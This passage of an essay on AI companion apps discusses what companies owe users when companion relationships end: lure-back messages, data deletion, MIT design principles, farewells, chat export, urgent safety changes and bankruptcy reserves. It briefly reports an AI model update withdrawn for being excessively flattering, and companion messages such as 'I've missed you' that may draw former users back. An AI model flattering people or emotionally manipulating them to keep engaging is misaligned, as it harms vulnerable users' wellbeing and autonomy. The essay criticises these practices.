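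Developers should not send messages that lure former users back. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants logged in to Replika several years after leaving, her companion greeted her with "I've missed you". She had already chosen to return, so this is only weak evidence of how such a message would affect someone who had not. Such messages still seem risky, because many people trying to quit describe relapses. There is a precedent in online dating, where a US regulator's order restricted deceptive advertising by Match Group, whose notifications had teased users with messages like "someone likes you". A former user might still need one factual message, such as notice of a deadline for saving chats.

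Companies should delete chats and personal data when users ask, mainly to protect their privacy. The evidence that deletion helps recovery is thin, because some people find old chats triggering and others treasure them. A company could let users choose between immediate deletion and a 30-day delay in which they can change their minds.

Finally, companies should study what happens to users after an ending, mainly because many of the other duties are based on forum posts, interviews and guesses. Companies can invite users to take surveys without anyone reading their conversations. Outside researchers should be free to publish the results, because a company has little reason to publicise harm it caused.

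### The MIT team's design principles

Poonsiriwong and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab, have gone furthest in designing an ending. They developed four principles from their study of forum posts and from the dual process model of grief, in which healthy mourners alternate between facing the loss and getting on with life. They illustrated the principles with mock-up screens that show the companion as a small cloud, chosen because clouds naturally form and disappear.

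| Principle | What the prototype does |
|---|---|
| Closure, not ambiguous loss | Invites a user who has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, to consider ending the relationship |
| Restoration, not rumination | Invites the user to "explore a new story", then reviews the social skills they have practised |
| Practice, not artificial intimacy | Labels role-play clearly, keeps an exit button visible and asks afterwards what the user learned |
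| Relatedness, not dependency | Suggests contacting a friend and helps the user write the message |

The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested any of this on users. They present the prototypes as material for discussion rather than finished products.

The third principle looks the most practical, because a clear label and an exit button are easy to add and could help even people who never face an ending. The first principle is riskier. On one screen, the companion proposes closure and says that what the user practised will "leave with you, not with me". A user who has finally phoned a friend might feel punished for it by losing the companion. The app would also need a lot of information about the user's life to judge their progress.

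The prototypes mostly assume a planned ending for a user who is doing well, but many users lose a companion to an update or a shutdown. In those cases, the team's advice to companies may be more useful than the prototypes. The team recommends phasing out features gradually and having "sunset modes", in which a companion can acknowledge an upcoming change during conversations.

The team also accepts that some users have no human relationships to move on to. One user realised they were transgender while talking to an AI companion, and the researchers cite this as a reason for designers to avoid paternalism. An app could harm such a person by repeatedly urging them towards unsupportive relatives. It would do better to ask what kind of company they want, if any.

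### When the duties conflict

Some users badly want to say goodbye, and a few kind words from the companion could help them accept that the relationship is over. But those words can also make someone stay. During a farewell conversation, one of Chen and Hiniker's participants began to doubt her decision to delete Replika.

Someone who is quitting still has a decision to make, and a farewell from the companion could sway it, so the app should simply confirm their choice and let the companion say goodbye only if they ask. If the company is closing the service, a farewell has less power to change anyone's mind, unless it comes with an advertisement for another app. Even during a shutdown, the companion should not claim to be afraid or in pain. The company should give the dates and other facts in its own name rather than through the character.

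Tone matters too. According to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch. Software developers might find this funny, but someone who considers GPT-4o a husband probably would not.

Moving a companion to another service may preserve a bond that the user values, or it may start months of failed attempts to recreate it. Companies can't reliably predict which will happen, so adults should usually decide for themselves. Companies also have a commercial interest in refusing all transfers, because users who can't take their data with them find it harder to switch to a competitor.

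A company could offer two files, one with the chats in readable form and another with the instructions and memories needed to rebuild the companion. Someone who only wants a keepsake could then download just the first. The company should also warn users that a rebuilt companion may behave differently, and it should never send intimate data to another service without fresh consent.

Sometimes a safety change is too urgent for a company to give users notice. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. Giving two weeks' notice would have kept the flattering version in use during that time. If a chatbot is encouraging people to harm themselves, the company should act at once, even if some users lose a companion they love.

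A company that must change a chatbot urgently is excused from warning users, but it still owes them an explanation. It can tell them the same day what changed, why, and whether the change is permanent, and it can limit the change to what safety requires. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Switching may have protected some people, but a user who didn't know about it could easily think the companion had suddenly turned cold.

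The company behind Replika could probably have warned adults outside Italy before it removed erotic role-play. Italy's regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately and gave it 20 days to meet its requirements. De Freitas and colleagues report that the company removed the feature worldwide without alerting users, whose companions began replying "let's change the subject". In March, it let people who had joined before February restore their old companions, which suggests that the removal outside Italy was less urgent than it looked.

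### Who pays when the company is insolvent?

A bankrupt company may be unable to afford much of this. At the rate Character.AI was losing money when it filed for bankruptcy, running for another 60 days would cost $16 million to $18 million. That is about two-thirds of the cash in the winning bid, or slightly more, and it would otherwise help repay creditors, who may include suppliers and staff. It is hard to argue that these creditors should pay for users to have two more months with their companions.

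Other duties cost so little that even a failing company can usually meet them. It can email its users, tell them honestly what might happen, keep an export button working and delete data on request. It should put these duties ahead of any attempt to keep conversations going.

The best time for a chatbot company to prepare for closing is while it still has money. *Abrupt Termination*, a clinician's blog post, describes realising that there was no real plan for patients if something happened to the writer. The clinician now has a contact list, a trusted person who knows what to do and a message ready to send. A chatbot company could similarly draft its closing notice, test its export tool and set aside enough money to keep old chats accessible for a month. That money would need legal protection from creditors, or it might be gone when users needed it.

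Users and investors would pay for this reserve through higher prices and lower returns. That seems fair, since both benefit while the service is running. Regulators could base the amount on the number of regular users to avoid overburdening small companies. Companies could also contribute to a shared fund, as travel firms in some countries do to help customers stranded when a tour operator fails.

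Whoever buys the service should also take on the duties, because the buyer gains the power to change or close the companions and, by Voinea and colleagues' reasoning, responsibility comes with that control. A court could make notice, export and deletion conditions of the sale. Bidders might then offer a little less, so creditors would bear some of the cost, but far less than if they had to fund the service themselves.
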